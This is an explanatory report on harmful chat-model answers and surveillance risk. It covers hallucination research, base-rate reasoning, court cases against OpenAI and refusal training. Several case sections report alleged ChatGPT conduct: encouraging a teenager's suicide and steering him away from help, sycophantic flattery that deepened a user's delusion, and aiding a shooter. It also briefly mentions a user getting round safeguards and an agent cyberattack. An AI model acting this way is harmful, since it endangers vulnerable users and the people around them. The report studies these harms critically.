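# Harmful answers from chat models and the risk of their use for surveillance

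## Harmful answers, surveillance and the terms used to study them

A chat model is a large language model that a company offers as a conversational product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People ask these models about medicines, drugs, the law, their moods and their quarrels. A harmful answer is one that could injure the user or someone else if the user acted on it. Chat models can also read and sort messages, posts and other records about people far faster than a human analyst can, which makes them useful to a government or company that wants to watch those people.

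Researchers described both problems before ChatGPT existed. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 risks, drawn from workshops at the AI company DeepMind and a literature review. It sorts them into six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. False medical or legal advice comes under misinformation, and surveillance under malicious uses. The paper also marks each risk as "observed" in language models or "anticipated", and it classes harm from false advice as observed and surveillance as anticipated.

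*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many such taxonomies, used this list as its initial framework, partly because other researchers cited it so often. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023) based a set of prompts for testing a model's safeguards on the list's six areas. The test set assumes a model that handles only text and cannot operate other software. This assumption matters little for testing answers about medicines, but it leaves out much of surveillance, which depends heavily on the data a model can access.

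### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model learns the probabilities in training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it further to behave like an assistant, which includes training it to decline some requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal.

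Pretraining does not label sentences as true or false. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that the likelihood of a sentence is a poor guide to its correctness, since "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings. A model almost always gets grammar and tone right because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a particular fact may appear there only once or not at all.

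Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In a follow-up in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if the training text contains no errors (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

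The proof ties writing to a simpler task, sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort them: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. If the model sorts badly, then many false statements carry about as much probability as true ones, and the model will sometimes produce them when it writes. The result is a lower bound:

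$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of output that is false, and err_sort is the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both corrections are small for a question like a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for each right one. Under simplified conditions, the bound also gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which appear often. By the same reasoning, a model should do better on the side effects of aspirin than on a rare interaction between two seldom-prescribed drugs, though the proof does not deal with medicine.

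Post-training should remove many of these errors, and it does remove some. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests hinder this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

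The *Nature* paper also reports tests in which the question stated the stakes. When the stakes were equivalent to losing three points for an error and gaining one for a correct answer, four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) all scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained every time. The stakes are at least as uneven for someone asking about a medicine.

There is some dispute about whether developers can eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The two positions are compatible if an abstention counts as a failure to match the truth but not as a falsehood. The SHS paper also describes another source of bad answers, sycophancy, which is a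 tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. It has little to do with missing facts. It arises because post-training rewards replies that human raters like, and raters tend to like replies that agree with them.

Current models' error rates depend heavily on the questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from early 2026 with 950 opening questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. In some of the remaining errors, the model cited a real source that did not support its claim. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports better results for newer models on a narrower subject. All seven models in its October 2025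 round hallucinated at least once. Of the nine in the June 2026 round, four made none of the errors the evaluation counted, and three others made one critical mistake each.

Ordinary factual questions produce fewer errors, but a reader has little chance of spotting them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chat models every day for ten weeks in 2026 for its study *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Most answers were accurate, but some were out of date and some changed from day to day. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, one DeepSeek reply named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Full Fact's chief executive said that the models gave right and wrong answers in the same confident tone.

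### Three kinds of harmful answer

False advice is the most familiar kind of harmful answer. For example, a user might ask whether two medicines are safe together, get an incorrect yes, and take both. Weidinger and colleagues describe errors about medical dosages and false legal advice that leads someone to break the law unintentionally.

An answer can also be accurate and dangerous. For example, a model might correctly tell someone who wants to poison a relative which substances a doctor would be likely to miss. Such answers don't fit neatly into the 2022 taxonomy. Its "information hazards" involve true information, but the examples are trade secrets, health diagnoses and private data, and its "malicious uses" are mostly fraud, disinformation and malware.

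In the remaining kind of harmful answer, the model encourages an intention that the user already has. For example, a man might write that he is going to confront his neighbour with a weapon, and the model might praise his resolve. Such a reply need not contain any false statements or any information that he lacked. Weidinger and colleagues cite an early case in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot replied "I think you should". *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an earlier version of the taxonomy, had a separate heading for leading users to unethical or illegal acts. The 2022 version covered this under false information, where it fits badly.

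The distinction matters because each kind of harm has a different remedy, though real conversations often mix the three. Better factual accuracy reduces false advice, but it does not stop a model from giving a would-be poisoner a correct answer, and may well make that answer more useful to him. Refusal can stop it, but a model that refuses too readily also turns away a nurse or worried parent with the same question. Reducing encouragement requires a model to disagree with its user at the right moment, which conflicts with the preference for agreeable replies.

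In all three, harm also depends on what somebody does next. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), which proposes a standard way of documenting such risks, separates harms that lie in the text itself from those that need some further action or condition. An insult, for example, hurts as soon as someone reads it. Bad advice about a medicine hurts only if someone follows it, so counting bad replies does not measure how many injuries they cause.

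### Collection, analysis and action

Surveillance means gathering and examining information about people to monitor them or act on what it reveals. It has three stages. Collection is obtaining the data, through cameras, phone taps, web scraping or purchase from data brokers. Analysis turns the data into a finding about someone, for example that she probably organised last week's protest. Action is what the watcher does in response, such as sending the police to visit her, dismissing her from her job or blocking her account.

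In surveillance, language models matter most for analysis, because so much of the data is text that somebody once had to read. They can also help with collection, since people confide in them. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. When someone acts on a finding, a wrong one can do as much damage as a right one. If a model wrongly guesses someone's sexual orientation and an official believes the guess, the person may still suffer discrimination.

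Mass surveillance starts with data on a whole population and searches it for people who fit a pattern, whereas targeted surveillance starts with a named suspect and a reason for suspicion, then gathers data on that person. Labour used to limit mass surveillance, which Weidinger and colleagues wrote had once needed millions of human analysts. They added that language models could conceivably make it cheaper and more effective, a point the security writer Bruce Schneier has since developed at length.

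### Who misuses the model and who is harmed

A harmful answer usually hurts the person who asked or someone near them. Often nobody has misused the model, as when a patient asks an honest question and gets a bad reply. Even when the user means harm, they are a customer whose conversation the provider can see.

In surveillance, the customer does the watching, and the people harmed may never have used a chat model. PromptRiskDB's *Illegitimate surveillance and censorship*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI risks, accordingly classes the cause as human and the intent as deliberate. User complaints will not reveal the problem, because an accurate summary of a thousand private messages satisfies the customer, and most of the people in those messages will never learn that a model processed them.

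Weidinger and colleagues recommend that providers monitor users to catch malicious use of their models. They also concede, in discussing disinformation, that judging a user's intention may take context that a provider cannot get without a risk to privacy. A company that scans conversations for violent plans and reports some users to the police is itself carrying out surveillance, because it collects and analyses what people write and acts on the results.

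### Precision, recall and base rate

Any such search flags some people it should have left alone and misses others it should have found. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that are flagged. The base rate is the share of real cases in the population searched.

In an invented example, a company scans a million conversations, 100 of which contain a genuine plan to hurt someone, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Its classifier, a program that labels each conversation as dangerous or not, catches 90 of the 100, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged conversations contain a genuine plan, so its precision is about 0.9%.

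If the same classifier is run on a million conversations of which one in ten is dangerous, it catches 90,000 real cases and raises 9,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 91%. Precision is higher only because dangerous conversations are more common. This is why a tool that works well on a short list of suspects can fail on a whole population, where real cases are nearly always rare. To reach even 50% precision in the first example, at the same recall, the company would have to cut its false alarms from 9,999 to 90. A stricter classifier could raise fewer false alarms, but it would usually miss more real cases.

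### What each kind of evidence can establish

Case reports and court files record what a model told a particular person and what happened afterwards, and sometimes include the whole conversation. They can prove that a kind of harm occurs, but not how often, because nobody counts the similar conversations that ended well. It is also hard to establish that the model caused the harm, since the person might have done the same without the model. A legal complaint is one side's account until a court has tested it.

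In a scripted test, researchers pose as users, send prepared prompts and score the replies. This measures how often a model gives harmful answers, but only for those prompts, on that model, at that time. The stroke evaluation shows how much results can change in eight months, and Full Fact's repeated questions show that answers may change from one day to the next. Scripted tests also don't measure how often real people ask similar questions.

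Trials with volunteers give better evidence of cause and effect. If researchers randomly assign people to use a model or do without it, a difference in their decisions is probably due to the model. For ethical reasons the danger has to be imaginary or mild, and people may behave differently when it is real. Usage data from logs of actual conversations can show how common a subject is. However, the provider normally holds the logs, and a classifier normally does the counting, so these counts have the same problem with rare cases.

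Much of the case about surveillance rests on theoretical argument, which can show what should follow if reading text becomes cheap, but not how large the effect is or whether anyone has acted on it. Inference experiments test one step in that argument. Researchers give a model text by people whose age, home town or identity they already know, and count how often it guesses correctly. This measures the model's ability on that sample, and its precision across a whole population may be far lower.

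When a provider discloses that a customer tried to use its model for surveillance, that proves the attempt took place. Such disclosures cover only the attempts that the provider noticed and chose to publish, and they miss most use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing. Legal rulings establish what a court thinks the law allows on a given set of facts. They carry authority that no experiment has, but a ruling that a practice is unlawful does not show that the practice has stopped.

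## Case reports and court records of harmful answers

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness who went to an emergency department and told staff that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had accidentally poisoned himself by replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, bought online, for three months. He told his doctors that he did so after consulting ChatGPT.

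Bromide poisoning, or bromism, can cause paranoia, hallucinations and poor coordination. It may have accounted for up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide, but it became rare after American regulators removed the chemical from medicines between 1975 and 1989. In this case, the doctors first saw a high chloride reading, because bromide is so similar to chloride that it can register as chloride on a common laboratory test. They reached the correct diagnosis after consulting poison control specialists.

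Within a day of admission the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug. A bromide test found 1,700 milligrams per litre of blood, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3). He spent three weeks in hospital, came off the antipsychotic before he left, and was still stable two weeks later.

The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide made him ill, but ChatGPT's part is much less certain. The man explained what he had done only after his psychosis began to improve, and the doctors never saw his chat logs. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, but Eichenberger and colleagues think ChatGPT's answer was probably about another use, such as cleaning. If so, the answer was accurate and became dangerous only when he applied it to food. The experiment was also his own idea. He had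 studied nutrition at college and read about the harms of table salt, and was surprised to find plenty of advice on cutting out sodium but none on cutting out chloride.

The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, to find out what the man might have read. Judging by the dates, he had used either that version or version 4. ChatGPT's answer included bromide and said that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning, and ChatGPT did not ask why they wanted to know, as a doctor presumably would have. This shows that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but not that the man received it, since replies vary between attempts and depend on earlier messages.

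Retellings of the case have left out some of this doubt. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an account for general readers, presents the swap as the chatbot's suggestion and says the doctors asked about ways to remove chloride from the diet. The question the doctors describe did not mention diet. This matters because bromide is a reasonable substitute for chloride in chemistry but a dangerous one in food. When a reporter for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* asked OpenAI about the case in 2025, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which exclude the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition and warn users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source.

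### Sam Nelson and Bowen Wan

Lawsuits often contain what the bromide report lacks, the model's actual words, though the plaintiffs choose which words to quote.

Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT gave him about recreational drugs. The Florida Attorney General, who has brought a separate case against the company, recounts their allegations in his *Complaint* (2026). The parents claim that ChatGPT gave their son personalised tips on getting a stronger high and over time began to push increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations. When he asked about taking kratom, a herbal supplement, with Xanax, an anti-anxiety medicine, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe.

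The attorney general also puts this more cautiously, writing that ChatGPT never suggested the combination could be deadly. A reply that listed side effects but left out the risk of death would fit this claim but not the stronger one. Only the full exchange can settle the point, but the attorney general cites a news article about the parents' suit instead.

The parents also have to show that their son acted on the reply. OpenAI could argue that someone already looking for a stronger high might have taken the drugs anyway. But a person who asks whether a mixture is safe may well not take it if told it could kill him.

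Bowen Wan's parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised her to reduce her epilepsy medication before she died, according to a headline in *From murders to suicides*, a Hindustan Times overview of the lawsuits against the company. Doctors sometimes reduce such medicines slowly and under supervision, so the same advice can be sound for one patient and fatal for another. A court would need to know what she told the model about her condition, whether she followed its reply, and whether a seizure killed her. Even these facts might not show that the advice caused her death, because people with epilepsy occasionally die suddenly while taking their medicine as prescribed.

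OpenAI's terms, which the company cited in the bromide case, are clearly relevant to a case like Wan's, but the Florida Attorney General argues that the company's advertising undermines them. He reproduces social media posts that promoted ChatGPT for managing users' healthcare, and complains that the company's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. He probably emphasizes the marketing so much because an ordinary user is more likely to have seen an advertisement than to have read the terms of service.

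### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. In extracts from their complaint quoted by the Florida Attorney General, they allege that when Adam expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT told him it would not try to talk him out of his feelings. They also allege that it helped him plan his death, wrote a suicide note for him and told him how to keep an injury from attracting attention. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone might find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to and told him to let their conversation be the place where someone saw him.

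Few of these replies depend on a factual error. If the parents are right, ChatGPT harmed their son by agreeing with him, giving him practical help and steering him away from people who could have intervened.

OpenAI denies this. In a court filing that Hindustan Times quotes, the company attributes any harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also claims that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he tried to get round its safeguards. It is hard to accept that conversations about suicide were unforeseeable, since Weidinger and colleagues had already cited a chatbot that encouraged a fictitious patient's suicide. The claim may be more plausible if OpenAI means the particular ways he avoided the safeguards.

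ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and also never refused to take part in these discussions, as the Florida Attorney General writes, because a single reply can recommend a helpline and then answer the question. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many messages Adam sent about suicide. If he sent 200, half the replies pointed him to help, but if he sent 5,000, only 2% did. It would also matter whether the referrals continued to the end or became rarer.

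Harmful answers may have become rarer, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, as Hindustan Times reports. This is probably because each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so a run of sympathetic and compliant replies makes another one more likely. Safety training that works well on a single alarming question may therefore work less well on the same question after months of intimate conversation.

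### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University and wounded six other people. Prosecutors later reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the attack. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her *Complaint* names Ikner as a defendant alongside the OpenAI companies.

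According to the Florida Attorney General's summary of her account, Ikner discussed Hitler, political violence and the Oklahoma City bombing with ChatGPT. He asked how many deaths it would take for a school shooting to get national attention, and the model described the factors that affect coverage. He asked when the student union was busiest, and it told him. When he asked about ammunition, it warned him of the danger to himself and then described a way to avoid it. Less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun minutes before he allegedly opened fire.

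These replies may all have been accurate, and several would have been harmless if someone else had asked. Students want to know when a building is busy, and journalism lecturers discuss what makes a crime national news. Joshi's case therefore depends on the sequence of exchanges. She claims that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to be able to recognise the threat. She does not have to choose between these explanations yet, because plaintiffs in US courts may plead alternatives.

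Her strongest link is probably the explanation of the gun, because it came just before the shooting and concerned something that the gunman needed to know. But a short web search might have told him the same thing. The sequence also looks more alarming now than it could have at the time. Somebody reading the log today knows how it ended, whereas OpenAI would have had to pick it out from the conversations of novelists, history students and gun owners. (The 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada raises that problem more sharply.)

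OpenAI said ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. The company describes ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. It has also invoked the First Amendment in Joshi's suit. Joshi told the court in October 2026 that the amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

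### Chat models as defective products

Many of these plaintiffs treat ChatGPT as a defective product. Under the American rule of strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Florida Attorney General pleads two tests for a defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. He adds that OpenAI had a safer alternative, which was to leave out the features that caused harm and act on its own scientists' warnings.

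Neither test is easy to apply to a chat model. Drivers expect brakes to work every time, but it is hard to say what reply an ordinary person expects to a question asked after months of conversation. Weighing risks against benefits requires estimating both, which is impossible from individual cases.

Plaintiffs usually add claims of negligence, which does require a lack of reasonable care, and of failure to warn users. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven suits from November 2025 in which plaintiffs in California also accuse OpenAI of wrongful death and assisted suicide. They want ChatGPT to end any conversation in which a user discusses self-harm and to alert an emergency contact when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. Ending the conversation could stop a harmful exchange but could also cut off someone who has nobody else to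 talk to at that moment.

Framing the claim around design also helps plaintiffs answer the free speech defence. If a court sees ChatGPT's replies as protected speech, a suit over their content faces serious constitutional difficulties. Plaintiffs can present a suit over a missing safeguard, or over a memory feature that is on by default, as a complaint about engineering. The boundary between design and content is unclear, however, because such a design can hurt people only through the text it produces.

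Sycophancy is one of the main design features in dispute. The Florida Attorney General claims that OpenAI deliberately built it in to keep users talking, collect more of their data and sell subscriptions. It may instead be a by-product of post-training on raters' preferences. Whether OpenAI intended it hardly affects a claim of defective design, since a feature can be defective either way. Intent matters more for claims of fraud and wilful deception, which depend on what OpenAI knew or should have known.

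### Florida's lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include negligence, product liability, unfair trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which covers conduct that damages public health or the rights of a whole community.

A state suing under consumer protection law has an advantage over a bereaved family because it can focus on what the company told the public and does not have to connect particular replies with a particular death. Florida's fraud count, for example, rests on OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". The state must show that this claim was untrue and that consumers relied on it, but it does not have to prove what Adam Raine would have done without ChatGPT. It still needs evidence of harm, because to show that a practice is unfair, it must prove a substantial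 injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by the product's benefits.

Florida is asking for damages, a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and a ban on collecting data from children under 13 without telling their parents and getting their consent. It also wants up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $375 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The maximum there was $5,000 per violation, so the same count in Florida could cost OpenAI $750 million.

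The attorney general's evidence is uneven. Apart from OpenAI's public statements, he alleges everything "upon information and belief", a legal formula for claims that a party believes but cannot confirm at first hand. Yet he often presents contested claims as facts, writing for instance that ChatGPT "manipulated" one man into suicide. He also draws heavily on news reports and on private lawsuits, including those over Nelson, Raine and the university shooting, so his complaint and the private suits do not independently confirm each other.

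OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that the count on children's data raised a question of federal law. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The judge decided only which court would hear the case, not whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

On 28 September, the attorney general asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. He also wants to stop the company from claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes and from letting it prolong conversations to keep users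 engaged.

Much of the motion has little to do with drug advice or suicide. It cites a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts data and AI models, and Altman's own calls for the industry to slow down. These may be good reasons to supervise the development of new models. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards.

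### The eight state suits of October 2026

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, a law written for products that children use.

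The factual claims resemble Florida's. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. No accepted test for this exists, so such an order could amount to a ban on developing them.

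Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the state attorneys general did not wait for federal rules on AI. Kansas's attorney general told reporters that the states would not wait for Congress.

OpenAI answered that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company also said ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need a parent's permission. It said the version for teenagers has safeguards that should reduce their exposure to self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or practical tasks, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

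Those figures may well be right, but they do not refute the allegation, because an average of 15 minutes is compatible with a small group of teenagers talking to ChatGPT for hours. Raine's case, like several of the others, involves very heavy use. The safeguards are a better defense if they work. Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced the teenage version. However, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

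The cases may end in settlements that compensate the plaintiffs and change the product, without a court deciding whether ChatGPT caused these injuries. Meta reached a settlement of this kind in August 2026, when it agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children. The agreement ended a trial over social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state.

### Why causation is hard to prove

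Plaintiffs write a complaint to win a case, and they quote the worst replies they can find. In his account of Adam Raine, the Florida Attorney General quotes only some of the replies that the parents had already selected for their complaint. One paragraph combines quotations from four different parts of the complaint, and some of the quotations join separate sentences with an ellipsis. This does not make the quotations false, and a reply that helps a child plan suicide is indefensible in almost any context. But a reader cannot tell from them how typical such replies were or what the user had written just before. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is selective in the same way.

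The users were also often troubled before they started talking to a chat model. For example, according to the Florida Attorney General, Stein-Erik Soelberg already suspected his mother of poisoning him when ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy. He killed her and then himself in August 2025. ChatGPT may have deepened his delusion, but a deepening delusion could also explain why he spent so much time talking to it.

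In OpenAI's 2025 data, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week. Hindustan Times notes that, with 900 million users, this is more than 1.35 million people a week. In a group that large and that distressed, some people would die soon after a conversation even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Others may be alive because a conversation led them to call someone, and court records don't include them.

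An investigator would like to compare what a person did with what the same person would have done that week without the model, but nobody can observe that. In the shooting case, the comparison would be with what Ikner would have done with only a search engine. In Nelson's case, it might be with what he would have done after asking his friends, some of whom could have given worse advice.

Courts require less proof of causation than scientists do. A civil plaintiff generally has to show only that causation is more likely than not, and the Florida Attorney General pleads that OpenAI's conduct was "a substantial factor", not the sole cause. American law also generally holds defendants liable even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so Raine's vulnerability would not excuse a product that made things worse. However, courts have traditionally treated a suicide or a crime as an independent act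 for which the defendant is not responsible, with exceptions where the defendant could have foreseen it, which is why the two sides argue so much about foreseeability. A verdict against OpenAI would show that a jury thought ChatGPT probably contributed to one death, but not whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate or how much it changes it.

The number of lawsuits doesn't indicate which company's model is most dangerous. ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, according to the states, so it would attract the most suits even if all chat models were equally risky. Families can also sue only over conversations they discover. Google faces a suit too, over conversations about suicide that took place on a school computer.

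### What full chat logs can show

Still, a complete chat log preserves the exact words, the time and usually the version of the model. When a patient says that a friend recommended a remedy, by contrast, his doctor has to rely on his memory of the conversation. A log could have shown Eichenberger and colleagues whether their patient had asked about food or cleaning, and whether he had ignored a warning.

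The order of the messages is especially useful because it can show whether the user or the model first mentioned a plan, whether the model offered unrequested help, and whether the user hesitated. Raine's message about wanting someone to stop him suggests that he had not made up his mind, which makes it more plausible that a different reply would have led to a different outcome. The message is also strong evidence of what the model did wrong, because the danger was explicit and he had practically asked for help.

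A complete log also lets an investigator count how often a chatbot agreed with or flattered a user. Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had made a revolutionary discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida Attorney General. These figures do not depend on which quotations a lawyer chooses. The log also shows that Brooks had doubts and asked whether ChatGPT was only role-playing. It replied that it was not and that he was not hallucinating. This exchange weakens the argument that he simply wanted somebody to play along.

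An investigator can rerun part of the conversation by giving a different model the same messages up to the harmful reply and seeing how it responds. If other models of the period regularly gave a safer answer, the plaintiffs have good evidence that a safer design was possible. The investigator could also compare the original reply with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour. But a rerun cannot show whether a safer answer would have led Nelson to put the drugs away or Raine to go to his parents.

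Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, so even a complete log of an exchange may make little sense without the stored memory that shaped it. Logs also do not record what the user read elsewhere, whom they talked to or what they did after closing the app.

### GPT-4o and its withdrawal

At least nine of these cases involve the same model, GPT-4o. The seven California suits of November 2025 blame the harm on its release without adequate safety work, and Raine used it too. In another suit, a woman claims that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes her complaint. Florida alleges that OpenAI compressed the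 model's safety evaluation into one week to launch before a Google product, as Tom's Hardware reports.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so these cases are poor evidence about the models people use now. GPT-4o may also appear in so many of them partly because it was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, and it would have featured in many tragedies even if it had been no worse than its rivals. Still, the bromide patient used an older model, so withdrawing GPT-4o cannot have removed every problem of this kind. Court records will always be slow to show whether its successors are safer. Joshi, for example, sued more than a year after her husband's death, when GPT-4o, which most of the other plaintiffs blame, had already been withdrawn.

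## How models are trained to refuse and what scripted tests found

Developers try to prevent harmful answers by writing rules for a model's behaviour, training the model to follow them, and running separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns. Outsiders can see little of this directly, so most researchers rely on scripted tests of the finished product.

### Written rules and refusal training

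OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it first released in 2024 and has revised several times. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. One of them forbids helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. System rules come next. OpenAI can vary them from product to product, but users and developers (businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models) cannot change them. Developers' instructions come third and users' instructions fourth. Guidelines come last. They cover matters such as tone, and a user can change them just by hinting at a preference. A user can therefore get ChatGPT to be blunt, but claiming to have permission should not get them help with hurting someone.

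The rules have no effect until developers train the model to follow them. In post-training, developers show the model many requests paired with good replies, some of them refusals, and adjust it to make such replies more probable. Then the model writes its own replies, and developers score them and adjust it to favour the kind that score well. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, also learn the text of the rules and can work out which ones apply.

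The model generalises from its training examples rather than following a list of forbidden topics, so it is likely to refuse a request that resembles the ones it learned to refuse. If a user presents the same request as homework, or as a question on behalf of a friend, it may resemble something the model learned to answer.

### Partial answers and classifiers

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models to either answer in full or decline. This works badly when the same question could come from a chemistry student or an arsonist, because the decision then depends on a guess about who is asking. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give what the company calls safe completions, which provide as much help as is safe and leave out the dangerous details.

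OpenAI's researchers describe the training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Each practice reply gets a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and another for safety, *s*. The reward is the product of the two:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

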